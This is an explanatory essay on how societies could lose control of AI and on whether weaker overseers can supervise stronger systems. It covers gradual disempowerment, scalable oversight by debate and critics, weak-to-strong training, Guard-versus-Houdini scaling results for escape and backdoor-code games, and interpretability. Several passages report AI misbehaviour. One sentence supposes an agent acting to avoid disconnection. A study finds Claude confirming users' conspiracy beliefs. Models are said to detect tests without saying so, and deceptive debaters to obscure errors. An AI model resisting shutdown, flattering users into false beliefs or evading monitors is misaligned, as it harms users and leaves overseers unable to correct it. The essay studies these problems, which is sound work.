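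A hospital's procedure for working without electronic records is not much of a fallback if nobody has practised it. Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched more than 80,000 safety reports from a US healthcare system and in 2018 described 76 that involved failures of electronic records. In nearly half of them, staff had no procedure for working without the records or didn't follow the one they had. The proportion across all such failures is probably lower, because people file safety reports when something goes wrong.

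A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the machine it replaces. Restarting a dead power grid takes "black-start" plants, which can start without outside electricity. In February 2021 a winter storm brought the Texas grid within minutes of collapse. Federal investigators found that most of its 28 black-start units had broken down, lost output or failed to start at some point during the storm. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model protects a company if a server fails, but not if the model has a dangerous flaw.

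Drills can reveal such problems before an emergency if they aren't too predictable. In a small simulator experiment published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with varied, unannounced faults coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had known what to expect. This fits the finding that 747 pilots gained little from their airlines' usual training in faulty instruments. Drills take staff away from their work, and a realistic one can cause an accident. Organisations therefore run most of them in simulators or at quiet times, which makes them less revealing.

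Using several suppliers also makes any one of them easier to drop. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists incidents that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day. From January 2025 to October 2026, these totalled 838 hours for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI, or a little over 5% of the time for each. If the two companies' incidents were independent, they would overlap about 0.3% of the time, or some 46 hours. The actual benefit of a second supplier is smaller because suppliers share equipment. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude together. An incident also may not stop the whole service, so the 5% overstates how long customers had nothing to use.

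Michael came to favour using several suppliers, and told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake with or without a dispute. But each extra model needs its own security approval, and staff have to learn its faults. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Switching to a supplier that a company has approved but never used may be nearly as hard as switching to a new one.

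Withdrawing a machine in stages lets an organisation move the easy work first and find hidden connections while the old system is still there, but the machine keeps running in the meantime. If a flaw does a little damage each month, a six-month withdrawal may cause less total harm than a sudden stop. If the flaw could do all its damage in an afternoon, a six-month plan is no protection, and the owner needs a fallback that works the same day.

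### Why not treat AI like electricity?

Most people could not bear to lose electricity for long, and no government could switch it all off without causing unacceptable harm. Yet people live with it fairly safely. If dependence on electricity is harmless, perhaps dependence on AI would be too.

A society needs to be able to stop the part of a technology that has gone wrong, not give up the whole technology. A circuit breaker cuts off a faulty kettle in a fraction of a second and leaves the rest of the street with power. An electrician can disconnect a house, and a grid operator can disconnect a power station while others make up the difference. Customers lose nothing when their electricity comes from a different plant, because all electricity is the same. C is therefore small for almost any faulty part of the grid, even though it is enormous for the grid as a whole.

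To provide this safety, US hospitals have to keep emergency generators that start within ten seconds, and run them under load every month. Blackouts still kill people. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, about 90 more people died in New York City than normally would have.

AI could become similarly safe if people could isolate a faulty system quickly and another could take over its work. But millions of users often rely on the same model, so a flaw in it can affect them all at once, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update. Rival models also aren't interchangeable in the way that current from two power stations is, as Pentagon staff found when they had to rebuild their workflows. And unlike an electrical appliance, an AI agent might act to avoid being disconnected. Many companies could reduce these risks by paying for fallbacks, but each has a reason to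 leave the expense to others, so a country may become unable to stop a machine even though none of its companies chose that outcome.

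## Can a society lose control without any machine seizing it?

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined how a society could lose control without anyone choosing it. A traveller reaches a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery, and he reads "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Butler partly influenced Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation.

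In the treatise, machines gain control without a revolt, as the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Machines improve quickly because people keep the best ones and scrap the rest, much as farmers breed cattle. People look after machines because it pays, and anyone who neglects them, or uses worse machines than his neighbours do, loses his livelihood. Every step therefore makes sense to the person who takes it.

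Even a small advantage in growth can eventually give people who use machines much more influence than people who refuse them. Suppose two workshops start out equal, and the one with good machines grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 2%. After 50 years, the first is more than four times the size of the second. The second owner can keep refusing machines on principle, but his refusal matters less and less to the town.

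The treatise also estimates that if people lost every tool, all their clothes and all their knowledge of mechanics, they would die out in six weeks, apart from a few wretched survivors. Butler gave no evidence for the figure, but he was right to count knowledge among the losses. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived on local fish and plants. Both men died within about ten weeks of reaching their abandoned depot, though they still had clothes and guns. A companion survived because the Yandruwandha fed him.

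In Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after a long argument about a laundry mangle. A civil war over the machines halves the population. Butler did not hold consistently to the novel's argument.

### Masters or limbs

Samuel Butler first tried out the idea that people could become slaves to machines in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He called for the destruction of every machine and argued that if this was impossible, people must already be slaves. But that impossibility would prove only that people depend on machines, just as they depend on farming and still decide what to plant.

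In the letter, Butler also predicted that machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need someone to feed and repair them and build new ones. He noticed that this need would end if machines could ever reproduce by themselves.

Two years later Butler took the opposite view in another article for the same paper, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"). He argued that machines are extra limbs, and that it is a mistake to think of them as creatures that might triumph over people. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", like Otto's, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, better machines make people more capable. But Butler thought that the limbs also shape their owners: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship."

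A shared machine can extend what everyone is able to do while leaving each person almost no say over it. A passenger doesn't control a train the way he controls his own foot, because he doesn't decide where the rails run or when the train leaves. If the only work is thirty miles away, he can hardly decide not to travel.

### Efficient means and changing ends

In *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul extended the argument from machines to methods. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including ways of organising an office or running a propaganda campaign. He argued that technique had become self-augmenting, growing almost without anyone deciding it should. Thousands of workers, teachers and engineers each make small improvements, and once enough have built up, nearly anyone with up-to-date training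 can take the next step. He pointed out that by 1939, researchers in five countries had got about equally far with splitting the atom.

Ellul stated two laws of technical progress. It is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it tends to grow geometrically because each new technique can combine with the existing ones. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs are useless, though, and no geometric growth lasts for ever. Ellul reported that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for 150 years, a 33,000-fold increase. Another 150 years at that rate would turn a million scientists into 33 billion.

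Ellul's first law is hard to test because he applied it to technique as a whole, not to any particular technique. The end of CFCs, for example, doesn't refute it, because he could have counted the chemicals that replaced them as further progress.

Ellul's main addition to Butler is his account of choice. Someone who prefers a traditional method can keep it and lose to competitors, or switch to the efficient method and win. Ellul concluded that either way "he has no freedom of choice". Some of his own examples count against this. He described companies that bought the patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use, and buyers who acquired working machines from England's largest glass factory in 1933 and destroyed them. Ellul expected capitalism to collapse because it held technique back like this. It has not collapsed, so owners can apparently reject an efficient machine and survive,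 at least if they can keep it from their rivals.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adapting their ends to suit the means they have. For example, someone who wants to get about comes to want a car, and then needs motorways and a supply of petrol. American schools used a computer-marked university entrance test that could assess only answers given by pencilling in boxes. Pupils spent much of their time practising for it, and officials began to worry that the pupils could no longer write.

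Winner thought that large, expensive systems are especially prone to this, because the people who run them can't risk surprises. A company may start out meeting demand for electricity, but once it has paid for a new power station it needs customers to want more, so it may start advertising electric heating.

Reverse adaptation makes it harder to tell whether people are in control. A society that has narrowed its goals to fit its machines could meet all of those goals, and the only sign that it had lost control would be that people used to want something else.

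Winner drew his theory largely from Ellul and other critics, and he accepted that markets also influence which inventions people make. The test example shows that reverse adaptation can happen, but also that people can notice it. The College Board, which runs the test, added a compulsory essay in 2005, nearly thirty years after Winner's book. It made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021.

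### Turning the machines off as suicide

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000), by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quotes a passage arguing that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have to accept all the machines' decisions, even though they had never deliberately handed over power or had it taken from them. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for people to make. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

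Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that it came from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought this did not answer the argument. Kaczynski had read Ellul, and much of the passage restates him. It adds that the drift becomes permanent if stopping the machines would do at least as much harm as leaving them on, because then no warning, however certain, would justify stopping them.

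That conclusion assumes that people let every alternative disappear. The passage also considers the case where people keep control of the machines, and predicts that a small elite will hold that control. So even if the drift never happens, most people might still lose their influence.

### Is this technological determinism?

Critics usually object that all these writers are technological determinists. In its strong form, technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology, but treats technology as the main cause of social change. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg classes Ellul among the "substantive" theorists, who hold that technology is never a neutral means, because how people do things determines who they are.

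The historian Alex Roland objects in *War and Technology* (2016) that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička (2026) adds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they adopt it.

This refutes the claim that nobody makes any choices, but not Butler's argument, in which people make choices at every step. The owner of the second workshop, like every other owner, is free to refuse machines, but whoever refuses alone goes out of business. To stay outside Roland's door, people often have to agree on it together and have some way to punish those who go through, as governments did with CFCs.

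Organised resistance can also fail. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines that threatened their wages. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills went on mechanising. The mill owners had Parliament and the army on their side, and the workers could not yet vote. Nothing about the machines themselves made the workers' defeat inevitable.

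### Gradual disempowerment

These older arguments leave a gap. If people still own the companies, run the governments and buy the products, why would their institutions stop serving them? In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) answer that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could end the need. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by a careers-advice organisation, breaks their argument into six claims. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

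1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work, thought and cooperation.
3. AI will increasingly replace people in that work, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
4. Systems that depend less on people will serve them less well.
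5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to correct the others.
6. People could therefore permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Workers replaced by AI lose their wages and their part in running companies. Culture currently spreads through human minds, so ideas that harm the people who hold them tend to falter eventually. Stories, arguments and companionship produced by AI could spread without that check. A state that needs people's taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably content. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social contributions supply about half of government revenue. A state that taxed a few AI companies and administered everything with software could ignore most of its citizens.

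The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because if systems keep serving people they no longer need, AI could do nearly all the work and people would have more free time.

There is good evidence that being needed gives people power. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of women in Iceland stopped work, including housework, and the country largely shut down for the day. Parliament passed an equal pay law the next year. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders of elite units refused, and the coup collapsed. If machines replaced factory workers and soldiers, only whoever controlled the machines would have this kind of veto.

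But being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had no vote and no wages. People can also be treated well without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in most democracies they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote.

Defenders of the premise can reply that pensioners are protected by working people, who collect the taxes, staff the courts and serve in the police, and who expect to grow old themselves. No society has replaced all of these workers, so there is no direct historical test. The premise is plausible, but nobody knows how strong the effect is, and the argument fails if people would lose only some influence.

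### How strongly do the losses reinforce each other?

Simple arithmetic shows why the fifth premise depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Let E be people's total loss of economic influence and P their loss of political influence, in points. Suppose AI directly causes an economic loss of A. Each point of political loss causes a further economic loss of b, for example because laws come to favour the companies that own AI, and each point of economic loss causes a political loss of c. Then

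E = A + bP and P = cE, so E = A / (1 − bc)

This holds as long as bc is less than 1. With A = 10 and b = 0.9, the economic loss grows from 10 points to about 53 if c is also 0.9, but only to about 18 if c is 0.5. If bc reaches 1, the loss keeps growing until it is complete. Influence can't really be measured in points, but the example shows that losses can reinforce each other and still stop at a modest level.

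The value of c may even be negative. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs may organise, vote differently and demand new laws. If each point of economic loss *raised* political influence by half a point, c would be −0.5, and the initial 10 points would shrink to about 7.

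Jedlička thinks that people's expectations can matter as much as the technology. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that people are about to lose control could cause an upheaval before any machine is capable of taking it. The belief could also lead people to prevent the loss, which would make the prediction false.

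This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as the likely outcome. It is weaker against a warning, and it doesn't address timing. Strikes and elections work while people have something to withhold. If people object only after employers and governments have stopped needing them, c could turn positive again. People can also use their influence to keep a machine, as users did when they got GPT-4o back.

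### What people hand over to Claude

People can also give up judgement in their own lives, which is easier to study than the fate of institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Since a single conversation seldom shows what a person values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming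 a user's delusion or a user repeatedly asking it to make personal decisions.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for a four-point scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

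Severe cases were rare:

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

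Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The models classified about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

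In one group of conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events, such as technical glitches, were proof of a conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote messages that users sent to partners and relatives and immediately regretted. Some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." Users had usually asked Claude to confirm their suspicions or write the messages, and few pushed back.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't theirs, probably because the models often identified these cases by expressions of regret.

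The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not establish why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation in isolation.

These findings are only indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment, because a man who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote has not lost any power over the economy. But the ratings weaken part of the second premise. People liked being told false things about their lives, so their choices as consumers may not keep companies serving their interests. A company that trained its models to maximise approval might make this worse. The researchers tested a model of the kind companies use to represent human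 preferences in training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. When they repeatedly picked the answers it scored highest, the share of disempowering ones neither rose nor fell much.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a rival species. Those earlier technologies changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. A new capability has to become a product, and organisations then have to rebuild their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

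They also distinguish intelligence from power. A crane is stronger than its operator, but its strength gives it no more power over the building site. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying tasks, monitoring systems and checking results. Companies have reason to keep these jobs because uncontrolled AI is bad for business.

So far, AI agents have spread quickly in software development and slowly in most other work, which only partly fits the essay's prediction. That prediction is mainly about adoption, so rapid improvement in the models does not refute it. Slow adoption gives people more time, which helps only if they use it. But it does little to answer Butler or Kulveit and colleagues, because their arguments are about slow change.

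The prediction about jobs is a better answer, because people who control the AI in a company still have influence over the company. But that answer depends on their control being real. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and developers who review agents' code often skim it. An economy could employ millions of people to oversee AI without their having much effect on how it runs.

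### Spending wealth that machines produce

People may not need jobs to have influence. Shareholders, for example, have power over a company without working in its factory. Voters can tax AI companies, owners can tell managers what to do, and courts can enforce both.

The closest existing comparison is a country that lives on oil, because producing oil takes few workers. Norway, a democracy long before it found large reserves in 1969, put the money into a public fund, and parliament decides how much to spend. Equatorial Guinea found its oil in the 1990s under a president who had taken power in 1979. He stayed in office, and most people remained poor while the national income rose sharply. Political scientists disagree about how far oil itself strengthens autocrats, but the two cases suggest that voters can direct wealth they don't produce if they control the state before the money arrives.

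Most people could also get richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000, while the share going to everyone except a small group of owners falls from 60% to 10%. This majority's income rises from 60 to 100, so they can buy more manufactured goods. But the supply of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, the majority's share of land falls from 60% to 10%. The same would apply to political advertising, which depends on outspending the other side.

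This is the best reply to gradual disempowerment, because it identifies something that can replace people's bargaining power as workers. But laws need enforcing, and a tax on AI companies depends on the state's willingness to collect it. A shareholder who can't understand the business depends on advice, perhaps from the AI she is supposed to be directing. Ownership also protects only owners. If a few hundred people owned all the machines, humans would still be in control, but it would be roughly the control by an elite that Kaczynski described.

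### Is more control always better?

In "A new control problem?", the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption, made in most writing on the subject, that it is good to have as much control over machines as possible. He points out that self-control is a virtue but controlling another person is usually wrong. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least symbolically, because this resembles wanting to own a person. Controlling a machine that works as part of its user can count as a form of self-control.

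Butler's two views of machines lead to the same division. People should fully control machines if they are limbs, but full control looks more like slavery if they are a new kind of creature. Butler counts a coachman among a rich man's limbs, along with a carriage and two horses, though the coachman may not have seen himself as a limb.

Nyholm's argument does not show that people should leave AI systems uncontrolled. A robot that only looks human cannot be wronged, and a symbolic objection is a weak reason to leave a dangerous machine running. If a machine had interests of its own, its owners would owe it some consideration, but they could still restrain it if it were dangerous, as people do with each other. The question is more useful when asked about whoever controls the AI. If one government or company controlled AI perfectly, there would be no risk of a runaway machine, but everyone else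 could be left with no control at all.

### What would favour each side

Both sides can accept a fall in workers' share of national income, so it would not settle the dispute. Its political effects would be better evidence. The fourth premise would look weak if voters responded by demanding and getting a larger share of what AI produces, but much stronger if governments that rely less on taxes from wages also became less responsive to what most voters want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, which would make such comparisons easier.

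Attempts to withdraw a system can also show whether people still control it. Suppose a clear majority wants a government to stop using AI to decide benefit claims, and stopping would be affordable. If majorities regularly get their way in such cases, people still have control. If officials keep agreeing in principle and then find that the system can't be removed, it has moved some way from servant to master, in Butler's terms. Such attempts would also test Jedlička's criticism by showing whether opposition changes how people use AI or only how they talk about it.

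A survey of satisfaction alone would not detect Winner's reverse adaptation. Researchers would need to record what a school or hospital wants to achieve before it adopts an AI system, then check years later whether it has met those aims or replaced them with ones the system can measure. To study individuals, researchers could ask Claude's users some months later whether they stand by the decisions it helped them make. High ratings on the day followed by widespread regret would suggest that people are losing control of their own choices. If most people were still content and could explain why, much of what looks like disempowerment may just be people taking advice.

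Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is the easiest to test. Employers could plant errors and count how often the people overseeing AI find and correct them. If overseers keep catching serious errors as the systems improve, jobs controlling AI can preserve real influence. If they catch fewer each year, people may keep these jobs long after losing that influence, unless they find ways to judge work they could not have done themselves.

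## Can weaker overseers control stronger systems?

People have long had to judge work they couldn't do themselves. A patient who can't perform surgery can still choose her surgeon and refuse the operation. A new minister directs officials who have worked on the subject for twenty years. Shareholders can dismiss the managers of a company that few of them could run.

Economists study these relationships as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a patient, relies on an agent, such as a surgeon, who knows more and wants something slightly different. If they wanted exactly the same thing, the agent's greater knowledge would only help the principal. But a surgeon paid for each operation may recommend operations too readily. An official may steer a minister towards the option that makes the least work for the department. A manager may buy a rival company because the heads of large firms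 earn more.

Principals mostly rely on four safeguards: rival experts, reputation, liability and results they can check. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who earns nothing from the operation. A surgeon with poor results loses referrals, and a negligent one can lose a lawsuit. The patient can also tell whether the pain has gone. Each safeguard has gaps. For example, around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Reported death rates fell, but the economist David Dranove and colleagues later found that such report cards also led surgeons to avoid very sick patients, who then did worse.

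A second opinion from another AI model may cost only a few pence, but it may be less independent than a second surgeon's. Two models have probably learned from much of the same text, whereas two surgeons may have trained in different hospitals under different teachers. A model's reputation is also less informative, because a company can replace the model overnight and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. But the company can test a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, which no hospital can do with a surgeon. Nobody can sue a model, so liability falls on the companies that build or use it. The threat of a lawsuit deters those companies only if a court can trace the harm and they can afford to pay.

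*The Oversight Game* (2025) models the relationship mathematically. An AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust it or spend effort checking it. The paper proves that minimal checking can be safe, but only under conditions that roughly tie the agent's interests to the person's. People overseeing an AI usually can't be sure that those conditions hold.

Checkable results carry over best, because a correct answer is correct whoever produced it.

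### Why checking can be easier than doing

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps or basic axioms by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows these rules, which requires no insight into prime numbers.

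Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust that the kernel works properly, that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms, and that the theorem as stated in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof, so experts can read them closely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need about 201 days for the first version and 21 hours for the second. The kernel can check either version, but the shorter one matters to people who want to know why the theorem is true.

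Most work has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, the small trusted program that checks every step of a proof. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps on a project and gets 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. On average one error remains, and the chance that the finished project has none is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The reviewer may also approve steps that are fine individually but don't fit together.

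Vague goals make oversight harder still. If a council asks an agent to improve the town's schools, no test can settle whether its plan is good, and people may disagree about what "improve" means. Results can also arrive too late. A pension fund might learn after twenty years that an AI system's investments were too risky, and by then it may no longer employ anyone who could manage the money another way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that training models on feedback about each step works well in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, but that open-ended work by agents often has nothing similar to check.

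### Debates and critics

Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, usually by using other machines. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018.

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 300-page lease lets her leave early. One system answers yes and quotes clause 12. The other quotes clause 240, which cancels clause 12 for the first year. The tenant can decide by reading two clauses and checking a date. Training rewards the system that persuades the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

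Debate can also reduce how much of a very long argument the judge has to check. If a chain of a million steps contains a mistake, the objecting system can say which half it is in, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step left to check. This assumes that the objector can find the mistake, but a dishonest debater might construct an argument so tangled that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the reasoning fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on the conditions under which debate still favours the truth.

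Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read in full, with advice from people who could. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as those judges. But the advisers in the 2023 experiment had more information than the judges but weren't more intelligent, so it provides weaker evidence about judging a system that reasons better than people do.

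Newer results suggest that people may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved people's judgements, but its effect on weaker models ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped AI judges in a narrower task, scoring a stronger model's answers for use in training. The difference between people and AI judges matters because people are too slow to judge millions of training examples, so developers would want AI to judge most of them.

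A simpler method is to have an AI critic list the faults in a piece of work and have a person check each one, since critics can invent faults. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. The same study found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether critics keep up therefore depends on which grows faster, models' skill at criticism or the difficulty of criticising their work.

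### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what would happen if people had to train a model that knew more than they did. Since no such model was available, a weak model took the part of the people. The OpenAI team had the weak model label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a stronger model on its labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

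share of gap closed = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The stronger model usually outperformed its weaker supervisor, probably because it already knew much of what it needed and used the labels mainly to identify the task. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, ordinary training closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct labels. Changing the training to favour GPT-4's own confident answers over the supervisor's labels raised that share to nearly 80%, bringing its performance to about the level of GPT-3.5. The methods worked much less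 well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to judging everyday work.

A strong student can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the supervisor must be fairly reliable, and that too much training on its labels makes the student worse. Burns and colleagues could measure their success only because they had the correct answers. People supervising a system that was actually more capable than they were wouldn't know how well it could perform, or how far short of that it was after training.

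### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". Each model got a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If G and H are the two ratings in a game, then

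chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven. The team also used a rating of each model's general ability, based on how people rank chatbots, to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points more capable overall:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
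| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard.

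These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Stages don't always help, because every one of them has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched, oversight succeeds 1% of the time in one stage and 0.3% of the time in four stages of 200 points each. If the task gives the Guard an 800-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and four succeed 88% of the time. Finding tasks that favour the overseer could therefore matter more than adding stages.

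The games are much simpler than real work, and the Houdinis deceived only because they were instructed to. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although a fault that one model misses could make the next overseer less reliable. So the percentages are a poor forecast for any real system, but they show that a method can work well when the capability gap is small and be nearly useless when it is large.

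AI companies may not be using these methods much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Looking inside the model

Engineers can record every number inside a model as it works, which gives them more direct access to its workings than a patient has to her surgeon's thoughts. Interpretability research tries to explain what those numbers mean. In principle, an overseer could use it to detect that a model has low confidence in its answer or has classified its input as a probable test, even if its output mentions neither.

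*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate the numbers inside a model into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of these numbers into a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even for making sense to people.

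A convincing explanation of an AI system can be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks filled with random numbers, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a careless analysis similarly seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

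Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less. The team's tools for turning a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

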